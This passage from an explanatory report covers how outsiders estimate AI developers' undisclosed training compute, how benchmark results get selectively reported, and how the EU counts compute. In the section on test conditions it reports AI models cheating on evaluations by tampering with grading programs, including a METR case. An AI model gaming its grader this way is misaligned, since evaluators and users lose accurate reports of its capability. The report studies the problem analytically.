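| Hardware and time | Type and number of chips, training time | Within 3 times either way if only utilisation is a guess; about 30 times if the hardware and time are guesses too |
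| Parameters and data | Parameters in use, amount of data, number of passes | Within 3 times either way if the developer reports them |
| Benchmark scores | Scores, and similar models with known compute | Depends on how alike the models are in efficiency |
| Spending | Compute bill, price per chip-hour, utilisation | Nearly 5 times between low and high assumptions |
| Power capacity | Gigawatts, mix of chips | About 25 to 30% either way for OpenAI |
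| Chip supply | Sales and shipments | About 1.5 times either way, for the supply of a type of chip |

The errors aren't strictly comparable because the hardware and parameter methods estimate the compute for one training run, whereas the power and supply methods estimate the capacity of a whole fleet of chips.

**Hardware and time.** The multiplication is simple, as the ImageGPT example showed, but one missing detail can make the result unreliable. In an example from Epoch AI, developers trained MedBERT, a medical language model, for a week on one V100 chip but didn't report which number format they used. That alone could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch AI gives such cases its middle confidence grade, which allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

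The usual formula for estimating training compute multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or word fragments) processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Models called mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count.

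Epoch AI checks the method on the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. A pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per word fragment. The developers trained on batches of 25,000 fragments for 300,000 steps:

3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7 × 10^18 FLOP

The shortcut formula, with the model's 213 million parameters, gives about 9.6 × 10^18. This is more than a third too high because some of those parameters only store a word lookup table, which takes no arithmetic to use. That error is small by the standards of this field. However, the formula can't be used for closed models if the developer withholds both the parameter count and the amount of data.

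Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores when it lacks the other inputs. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of a model whose developer hasn't disclosed it. It repeats this across many benchmarks and checks the fit by leaving some results out.

This method assumes that a developer that withholds its compute figure needs about as much compute as others to reach a given score. If the developer is more efficient and needs only a third as much, the estimate will be three times too high, and the developer may have withheld the figure to hide that advantage. Epoch AI reduces the problem by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, but it has to judge that similarity as an outsider. It also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because it derived the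 estimates from the scores.

**Spending.** Denain and Wu convert between FLOP and dollars using a chip's peak speed, its utilisation and the price of an hour's rental:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100, they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for most of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. An outsider who knew that a developer had spent exactly $100 million on such training could use the same formula to estimate the compute. The estimate would range from 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, at the lowest utilisation and highest price, to 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, at the highest utilisation and lowest price. The realistic range is somewhat narrower, because both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together.

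**Power capacity.** OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time, and it did so in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert gigawatts into an estimated number of chips. The 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 probably cover only the computing equipment, but Epoch AI gives a 10% weight to the possibility that they include cooling and other overheads.

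Epoch AI then assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix at about that time. The mix matters because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak computing speed of one H100. By its figures for power draw, OpenAI's capacity would be about 1.3 million H100 equivalents if all the chips were H100s and about 2.4 million if all were Nvidia's newer GB200s. With the likely mix, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

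Epoch AI checked the result against press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on rented computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The spending figures imply 1.64 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, about a third more than the 384,000 estimated from power. The agreement for 2025 is encouraging because the two methods share few inputs, though a wrong assumption about which chips OpenAI rents could affect both.

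The evidence on Anthropic conflicts more. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. The memo may also be biased because OpenAI was describing a competitor, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error.

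**From chips to FLOP.** In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for five developers' capacity at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median, H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
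| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, since outsiders don't know how much of the parent company's computing each one gets. Epoch AI produces the intervals by drawing values for the uncertain inputs many times and taking the range that covers the middle 90% of the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which introduces the estimates, acknowledges "some guesswork" in choosing those inputs. The intervals therefore partly express the researchers' judgement, and they don't have the track record of a weather forecast.

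Compute used also depends on how much of the available capacity is utilised. A million H100s running all year at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP, or 125 of the units in the invented example. If OpenAI had averaged a million H100 equivalents at that utilisation during 2025 and spent half its compute on R&D, roughly the share Epoch AI gives, its R&D compute would be around 60 units. With the other assumptions unchanged, the estimate would be 47 units at 30% utilisation and 78 at 50%. These estimates can be used to distinguish a large developer from a small one, but they are too coarse to replace a reported figure.

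**Chip supply.** The world's supply of AI chips sets an upper limit on the compute that all developers together can have used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compiles estimates from company accounts, analysts and the press. For most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia reports its chip revenue and has disclosed some shipments. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips.

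The world's chip supply sets only a loose limit on frontier developers' compute. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million, and the upper ends of its intervals add up to 8.8 million, so the limit excludes none of the totals it considered likely. Most of the remaining chips serve cloud customers, smaller AI companies and systems that choose advertisements or videos, and an analyst would have to subtract those uses to get a tighter limit.

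An upper limit on one company's compute can be more useful. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and had only just begun to rent more, so Meta's AI laboratory is unlikely to have used much more than that. Any such limit also needs a date, because supply grows quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

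### Putting limits on the total

In the invented example, C, D and E report 30 units between them. The quickest way to fill the two gaps is to give A and B the reporters' average of 10 units each, for an estimated total of 50, half the true total of 100. This method in effect assumes that the figures are missing completely at random, and a reader who sees only the estimate can't tell that it is too low.

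A safer method is to state the lowest and highest totals that fit the evidence. Suppose an analyst is confident, from what is known about the companies' data centres, that neither A nor B used more than 60 units. Each silent developer then used between 0 and 60:

lowest total = 30 + 0 + 0 = 30
highest total = 30 + 60 + 60 = 150

Now suppose that independent data on chip supply show that all five developers together used at most 110 units. The range narrows to between 30 and 110. Because the supply limit applies to A and B jointly, either could still have used 60 units, but not both.

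Statisticians call such limits bounds. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for reporting bounds first and then adding stronger assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each assumption affects the answer. A lower limit of zero is very cautious for a company that has just released a leading model. If the analyst can show that such a model needs at least 10 units, the range narrows to 50 to 110, and anyone who doubts that minimum can still use the wider range.

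Bounds differ from the intervals around Epoch AI's estimates. The true total must lie between the bounds if the assumptions are right, but no value between them is more likely than another, including the midpoint of 70. The range narrows when a silent developer publishes or somebody finds better limits on what A and B could have used, but not when analysts study the same three reporters more closely.

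When analysts use Epoch AI's estimates instead of hard limits, each 90% interval has a 10% chance of missing the true value, and errors may be shared across estimates. Denain and Wu, for instance, assume that utilisation and rental prices depend largely on the market, so they apply one utilisation and one price to all models in each round of their simulation. Separate values for each model would have made the errors partly cancel, and the total would have looked more certain than it was.

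### Reading a trend

Gaps do more damage when they change over time. Suppose that a year earlier all five developers had reported, with figures of 20, 15, 8, 5 and 2 units:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 50 | 100 |
| Reported total | 50 | 30 |
| Average reported figure | 10 | 10 |

The reported total falls by 40% while the true total doubles. The average reported figure doesn't change, and a reader could easily take that as evidence that the industry had stopped growing.

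Stanford HAI found that reported parameter counts had stayed near one trillion while disclosure dropped. The reported counts would look the same whether developers stopped making models larger, for example because they found better uses for the compute, or the largest models grew and their developers stopped reporting the size.

Comparing the same developers in both years removes part of the problem. C, D and E went from 15 units to 30, so their compute doubled. If A and B also doubled, from 35 to 70, the total is 100, which happens to be right. The analyst has no proof that they grew at the same rate, but if they didn't cut back, they used at least 35 units this year, and the total is at least 65. Together with the supply limit, this gives a range of 65 to 110.

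The new range is still wide, but its lower end is above last year's total of 50. So as long as A and B didn't shrink, the analyst can conclude that industry compute grew, despite how the reported figures look. A developer's old disclosures are therefore still somewhat useful after it stops reporting.

### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds include cases that few people would believe, such as A and B using nothing. A sensitivity analysis shows how the answer changes as one uncertain assumption moves through its plausible range. Here the natural one to vary is the ratio, k, of the silent developers' average to the reporters' average of 10. The estimated total is 30 + 20k:

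| Silent developers' average compared with reporters' | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Half as much (k = 0.5) | 40 |
| The same (k = 1) | 50 |
| Twice as much (k = 2) | 70 |
| Three times as much (k = 3) | 90 |
| Four times as much (k = 4) | 110, the supply limit |

The analyst can't know that the true value of k is 3.5, but can use the table to find the assumption on which a decision depends. If a government would expand its oversight once the industry passed 80 units, the decision depends on whether the silent developers average more than 2.5 times as much as the reporters. People who know the industry can argue about that with evidence on chips, data centres and products, but they would have much less to say about whether data are missing at random.

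Denain and Wu estimated that 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending went to final training runs. But MiniMax hadn't published enough about its video model, Hailuo 02, for a close estimate of the model's training cost, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models cut the share to about 12%, near the figure for OpenAI.

So the apparent difference between MiniMax and OpenAI depends heavily on one poorly documented group of models. Final runs take a minority of the spending either way. Denain and Wu explain that the lower share is too low because they removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but couldn't remove its experiments from the R&D total.

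An estimate of industry compute should come with the reported total and the number of developers that reported nothing. It should also give the bounds, the assumptions behind them, and how far those assumptions would have to change to reverse the conclusion. When most of the compute is missing, a single figure mainly reflects how the analyst filled the gaps. Costa similarly says forecasters should state how they handled missing data along with any date they predict.

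### When a selection model helps

A selection model is meant to correct for the gaps by modelling how they arose. It has one equation for how much compute a developer uses and another for how likely the developer is to publish that figure. The best-known version, published by James Heckman in 1979, allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to be correlated. If developers with unexpectedly high compute are less likely to publish, the model gives higher estimates for those that don't publish.

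The cut-off from the economics of disclosure works as a simple selection model. With C publishing too, A and B must each have used more than 15 units if high figures are unwelcome, so the total is between 60 and the supply limit of 110. If high figures are welcome, A and B each used less than 5, and the total is between 30 and 40.

Both ranges are narrower than the original 30 to 110, but only because of the assumed motive, and they don't overlap. Last year's figures can help the analyst choose between them, since the second version would require A to have fallen from 20 units to fewer than 5 while its competitors doubled.

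Heckman's model has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. The analyst never sees the compute of developers that don't report it, so the estimated correlation often depends on assuming that the unexplained parts follow a bell curve. Nobody can check that assumption for the missing half of the data. With five developers, or even the 27 closed systems in Costa's sample, a small change in the assumption could change the result substantially.

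The model is more reliable when something unrelated to their compute makes developers publish. Their figures then show what comparable developers that don't publish are probably using. Stock-exchange listings led MiniMax and Z.ai to reveal their spending, but listing is related to compute because companies often list to raise money for chips. The two companies are also much smaller than the frontier developers that don't publish. In the periods that Denain and Wu studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024.

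A better test would be a law that required developers in one country to report while similar developers elsewhere could choose, provided that both groups were large enough. Until such a test is available, a selection model is best used as one more scenario in a sensitivity analysis, with the assumed motive for withholding stated next to the result.

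## How capability results are selectively reported

Readers can see when a developer withholds its training compute, but selective reporting of capability results is harder to spot. Almost every new model comes with a table of benchmark scores, and a reader can't tell from the table which results the developer left out. The table can mislead even if every score is accurate, because the developer chooses the tests, the version of the model, the testing conditions and when to publish.

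### Omitted benchmarks

Suppose a developer runs 20 benchmarks on a new model that is exactly as capable as its predecessor. Random error will push about half the scores up and half down. If the changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the developer publishes only the rises, it will report an average gain of 2.4 points across about ten benchmarks.

A developer could rule out selective reporting by naming its tests before running them. Otherwise, outsiders have to guess which tests it ran. Omissions often have ordinary explanations. On some benchmarks, all the leading models already score near 100%. Others turn out to contain wrong answers, and a test of image understanding doesn't apply to a model that reads only text.

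Independent testers fill some of the gaps, but there are few of them. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from one programme, METR's time-horizon tests. He chose many of his records with those tests in mind, so the share in the whole literature is probably lower. Still, if METR doesn't test a model, a reader may struggle to find a comparable result elsewhere.

### The best of several variants

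Late in development, a company usually has several versions of a model that differ in their training data or settings. If it tests them all and publishes only the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if every test was fair. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions tested.

A measured score is the variant's true ability plus some error. If N variants are equally able, the one that scores highest is simply the one with the luckiest error. When the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score lies above the true value by an average of

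∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx standard deviations

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is smaller than x. Any of the N variants could win, and a variant with error x wins if the other N − 1 errors are all smaller. For ten variants, the integral is about 1.54.

On a benchmark of 400 questions, a model with a true score of 70% has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points from the luck of which questions the test contains. The effect of selection would be:

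| Variants tested | Average excess, in standard deviations | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.5% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 75.2% |

The excess grows quickly over the first few variants tested and more slowly after that, so knowing whether a developer tested 1 variant or 10 matters more than knowing whether it tested 40 or 50.

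These figures are too high for most real families of models, because variants trained from the same base tend to get the same questions right and wrong. If every pair of variants has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). But ρ is hard to determine. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it for five versions of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which the leaderboard they studied uses to rank models. The smaller benchmark had less than a tenth of the questions but produced about 91% of the random variation in that average.

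Treating the subjects covered by the larger benchmark as the random element, instead of the individual questions, raised the correlation in the average score to 0.92. With ten variants, the average excess falls from 1.13 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.46 to 0.44 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.92. Outsiders can't measure the correlation for a developer's private variants.

For each assumed correlation between variants, Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its lead over a competitor stopped being statistically convincing. In their illustrations, 27 related variants require the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones.

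They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to be convincing even without selective reporting. One of the other three leads was no longer convincing once they allowed for three hidden variants. So for neighbouring models on this leaderboard, measurement error is a bigger problem than hidden selection. Selection matters for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing, which are the ones developers are most likely to advertise.

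### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of hidden selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests from the site and identified the makers of unnamed models, partly from the models' answers about who had trained them. They found that some companies tested many variants privately and published a score only for the one they preferred. In March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another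 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. Google had ten private variants.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same version of the paper still gives about 100 points from ten variants. The team also ran two small trials on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

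LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ, not on data from the site. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It added that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test models privately.

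Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. But most of the gap between 11 points and 50 comes from what each side measures, and an example in the appendix of *The Leaderboard Illusion* can be used to separate the two effects. A developer tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes, which leaves a measurement error of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 56 points, using the approximation √(2 ln N) for N variants. This approximation overestimates the gain, giving 2.15 standard deviations instead of 1.54 at N = 10. An exact calculation for the 50 variants gives about 47 points.

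About 43 of those 47 points are real, because the developer has found a variant that voters prefer. The other 4 or so are luck and would disappear with new votes. If all 50 variants were identical, the whole gain would be luck, at about 14 points, which is not far from LMArena's figure.

LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That reasoning largely works for people choosing among released models, if they want what the site's voters want. But it doesn't work for comparing developers, because a company with 50 entries can outrank one that has a stronger set of models but only one entry. Forecasters have the same problem if developers test more private variants each year, because scores would rise partly from the extra testing.

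Private testing also gives a developer more of the prompts that people type into the site. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Still, a developer can raise one capability figure a great deal without a similar gain elsewhere.

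### How the rules changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap private testing at a disclosed number, such as three variants at a time. LMArena made a weaker promise: if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release.

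The rules that LMArena (2025) published that September were broader in one respect, because they treat any score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however many variants the developer tested. The rules set no threshold for how many votes are enough. The operators also began listing every model they had retired. In the April 2026 version, Arena (2026), as the organisation now calls itself, still lets developers test several private variants and withdraw them during testing, and sends the results only to the developer, but nobody can stop a public model's test once it has begun.

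The rule uses new votes to remove luck from the winning variant's score, but luck is the smaller part of the gain in the 50-variant example. Readers still don't learn how many variants the developer tried or how the others scored.

The 2026 rules deal more firmly with developers testing one model and releasing another, a problem that Llama 4 exposed. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard that it had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version as a separate entry. A developer that wants a leaderboard score for a model it is about to release must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested.

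### Test conditions

Two accurate scores for the same model can differ widely because of test conditions, most simply the number of attempts allowed. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on each independent try, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five tries (1 − 0.6^5). Both "solves 40% of tasks" and "solves 92% of tasks" could describe this model. The higher figure is useful to a customer who can easily check answers, such as a programmer with automatic tests, but misleading to one who can't.

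A model's score can also depend heavily on its harness, the software that passes it the task, runs its tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model can still see.

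Both results came out on the day Astra launched, so the 37-point gap doesn't reflect progress over time. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other developers' models. A reader who saw only that figure wouldn't know how much more Astra could do with software built for it, while someone who saw only 99.9% would think the test was solved and might compare the figure with a competitor's score from the standard harness.

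Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs in which an AI model cheats, for example by tampering with the program that marks its work. Suppose that in 100 runs of tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds without cheating in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the evaluator discards those 20 runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. That task length is the model's 50% time horizon under the first method, and the other two methods give a longer horizon.

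METR ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It published three time horizons for the model, each based on a different treatment of cheating, and cautioned that the results weren't robust. If it had published only one, readers wouldn't have known the range or that the model cheated often enough to affect the result. Neither METR nor the ARC Prize Foundation hid anything in these cases, but a developer can quote one of the numbers in an announcement and leave out the others without making a false statement.

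Labels help when they are specific. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records entries such as "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)", which names the model, its reasoning-effort setting, and the harness. In August 2026, Arena replaced an image model's scores because it had been accessing the model through another company's service instead of the maker's own. Readers of the earlier scores would have had no reason to think the supplier mattered.

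### Late, thin and missing documentation

Readers usually have to look for test conditions in the system card, also called a model card, where the developer describes a model's tests, limits and safety measures. Developers sometimes publish this card late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. That can be a fair reason for a minor model, but it lets the developer decide which of its models are minor.

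When developers do publish results, they report them better than they explain them. Wan and colleagues reviewed all of each company's public documents, not only its system cards, and found that companies tended to report capability and risk tests for their main models but often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

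Wan and colleagues also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking low but have little reason to try to rank high. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 shows that a company can publish most of the information, though IBM has less to lose because it isn't competing to build the most capable models.

Sometimes information is missing because nobody has asked for it. When the researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. A firm with a strong motive to hide those details would presumably have refused.

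Models that a company uses only internally are also missing from the capability record, partly because of leaderboard rules. Arena lists only models that are publicly available or soon will be, and it removes the others when their tests end. The record can therefore lag behind the most capable existing models.

### Reading a release

Before reading an announcement, it is best to list the results to look for, because a long table of good scores makes missing ones easy to overlook. The list should include the tests in the developer's previous system card, those its competitors report, and any its safety policy promises. For each test, the reader can then note whether the developer published a result, whether it stated the conditions, and what might innocently explain a gap.

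| What is missing | Innocent explanation | Evidence against that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark from the previous release | Scores were near the maximum, or the test had errors | Competitors still report it, and their scores still differ |
| The number of variants tested | There was only one | Several of the developer's unnamed models appeared on a leaderboard |
| Harness, attempts or reasoning effort | The announcement is only a summary | The full system card omits them too |
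| The system card | An earlier card covers a minor update | The developer advertises a large gain in capability |
| A dangerous-capability result | The details would help an attacker, so only auditors or a government have them | The developer doesn't give even an overall judgement |
| An independent result | The evaluator hasn't finished | The evaluator has already tested newer models from competitors |
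| Any result for an unreleased model | Development is still under way | Staff already rely on the model for their work |

Suppose developer A from the invented example reported eight benchmarks for its last model and reports six for the new one, four of them from the old list. Scores on one of the four missing tests had reached 98%, and A's competitors have dropped it too, so its absence means little. Another missing test measures performance on long programming tasks, where A's last model trailed its competitors. The competitors still report that test, and A hasn't explained why it stopped. The omission is worth asking the company about, though it doesn't prove that the new model did badly.

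The next step is to compare the results that A did publish with its earlier ones under the same conditions. Suppose A's score on a coding benchmark rose from 60% to 78%, but the old score was based on one attempt per task and the new one on five. An independent tester gets 66% with one attempt. The gain with one attempt is then about 6 points, and the other 12 probably come from the extra attempts, unless the tester's harness lowered the model's score.

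Results from two versions of a test may not be comparable, even if the test keeps its name. Costa compared seven models' results on two versions of METR's time-horizon test and found that the relative gaps between models were wider on the new version. He estimated that a model with twice another's horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. Seven models are too few to give a reliable conversion rate, but they are enough to show that drawing one trend line through both versions is risky. Arena changed two of its scoring rules for AI agents in the autumn of 2026, and after one of the changes many models moved on its leaderboard, although the models themselves hadn't changed.

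Readers should scrutinize independent results as closely as the developer's own. An outside tester may have had less time with the model, a weaker harness or less compute, and any of these can make a model look less capable than it is. When an independent score is lower than the developer's, readers should compare the test conditions before concluding that the developer exaggerated. If the developer hasn't published its conditions, outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, and the honest course is to report both scores.

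## Defining the compute figure to be reported

Readers can't add up compute figures that developers have counted in different ways. If one company reports its final training run and another reports everything its research chips did all year, the sum is meaningless. A loose definition also lets a developer leave most of its compute out of its report while still answering truthfully. The developer reads "training compute" as narrowly as it can, and analysts don't look for the rest because no figure appears to be missing.

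### Three true answers from one developer

Suppose developer A's 40 units are its R&D compute and exclude what it used to serve customers. The developer pre-trained the models it released, then refined them in later stages (post-training). It used other models to write some of the training text (synthetic data). It also trained a large "teacher" model that it never released, and taught the released models to imitate the teacher's outputs (distillation). The remaining compute went to failed runs, experiments, evaluation and AI assistants for its researchers.

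| Use of compute | Final pre-training only | Everything that shaped the released models | All R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Post-training | – | 6 | 6 |
| Synthetic data | – | 4 | 4 |
| Training the teacher | – | 7 | 7 |
| Failed runs | – | – | 5 |
| Experiments | – | – | 7 |
| Evaluation | – | – | 1 |
| AI assistants for researchers | – | – | 2 |
| A's reported figure | 8 | 25 | 40 |

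If the other four developers report all their R&D compute, the industry total comes to 68, 85 or 100 units, depending on which figure A chooses. If A reports 8 units, it appears smaller than D, which used 10. A could also change definitions between years. It used 20 units last year, so if it reported all of them then and only final pre-training this year, its published compute would fall by 60% although its real compute doubled.

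### One model or the whole company

Lawmakers usually ask about a single model because they want to know whether it needs oversight. Company-wide figures are better for calculating an industry total, since figures for released models omit most of the compute developers use for R&D. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

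The differences between these shares matter as much as their small size. If one company had OpenAI's share and another had MiniMax's, and each spent $1 billion on R&D compute, they would report $96 million and $226 million for final runs alone. Requiring every company to report only final runs would therefore be consistent but would still misrank companies. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to have higher shares, because they can copy methods that the leaders found by experiment. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle whether it is right.

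Figures for individual models also overlap. If A builds three releases on the same pre-trained model and includes the 8 units of pre-training in each one's figure, anyone who adds up the figures counts 24 units of pre-training instead of 8. Denain and Wu avoid this by counting a base model once when its developer releases both the base and a fine-tuned version. A company-wide figure also avoids it, and the company doesn't have to decide which model each experiment belonged to.

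A company's compute figure needs a rule for which legal entities it covers. Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't divide a project into pieces that each look small. For an industry total, the partners would also have to agree which of them reports the joint work.

### Which stages of development count

In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that pre-training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, so leaving out the rest made little difference. Developers have since put much more compute into reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

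The article's main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1 at its high reasoning setting. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 50% to 95%. o1's extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The writers acknowledge that they are guessing at the amount, and that o1 may not have been based on GPT-4o. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, which doesn't use training compute.

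The article estimated that reasoning-training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of training compute. Growth that fast can't continue for long once reasoning training reaches the scale of a company's whole chip fleet, but even a short period of it is enough to make a pre-training figure out of date.

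Other techniques shift compute to steps that the usual count leaves out. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Generating synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model that relied unusually heavily on such data, took compute equal to about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget. Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during training, and most counting rules exclude the compute used to train them.

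These objections are strongest against using compute to predict what a single model can do. Total R&D compute still measures the resources companies put into development, whatever stage they use them in. The article likewise defends compute as a way to identify models that deserve scrutiny, partly because auditors can check it after training.

### The European Union's counting rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain one of the few official sets of rules for counting compute. They define "training compute" in two ways. For most general-purpose models, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To determine whether a model is in the most capable class, which the AI Act says may pose "systemic risk", the developer has to estimate its cumulative training compute, which generally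 means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The developer must include:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters;
- generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including the data it throws away, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100;
- the training of any existing model whose parameters it merged into the new one or used as a starting point.

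It may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluation and other purely diagnostic work;
- research and failed experiments that improved the model only through what people learned from them;
- the training of teacher models used in distillation, and of auxiliary models such as reward models;
- repeated calculations that save memory.

Under the cumulative rule, A would count its pre-training, post-training and private synthetic data, for a total of 18 units. It could omit the 7 units spent on the teacher, although the released models learned from it. A developer that used 9 units to train a teacher and 1 unit to distill it into a product could report roughly a tenth of the compute behind the product, unless it had to report the teacher separately.

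These choices are reasonable for their purpose, which is to let a developer judge whether one model has crossed a threshold. They are less suitable for calculating an industry's total compute. If E builds on A's open-weight model, the Commission's rules require E to include the compute A used to train it, so adding both companies' figures would count that compute twice.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. It expects the list of exclusions to change with the technology. Outsiders' estimates may follow different rules. Epoch AI, for example, counts pre-training and post-training compute but excludes synthetic data generation.

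### Training models or running them

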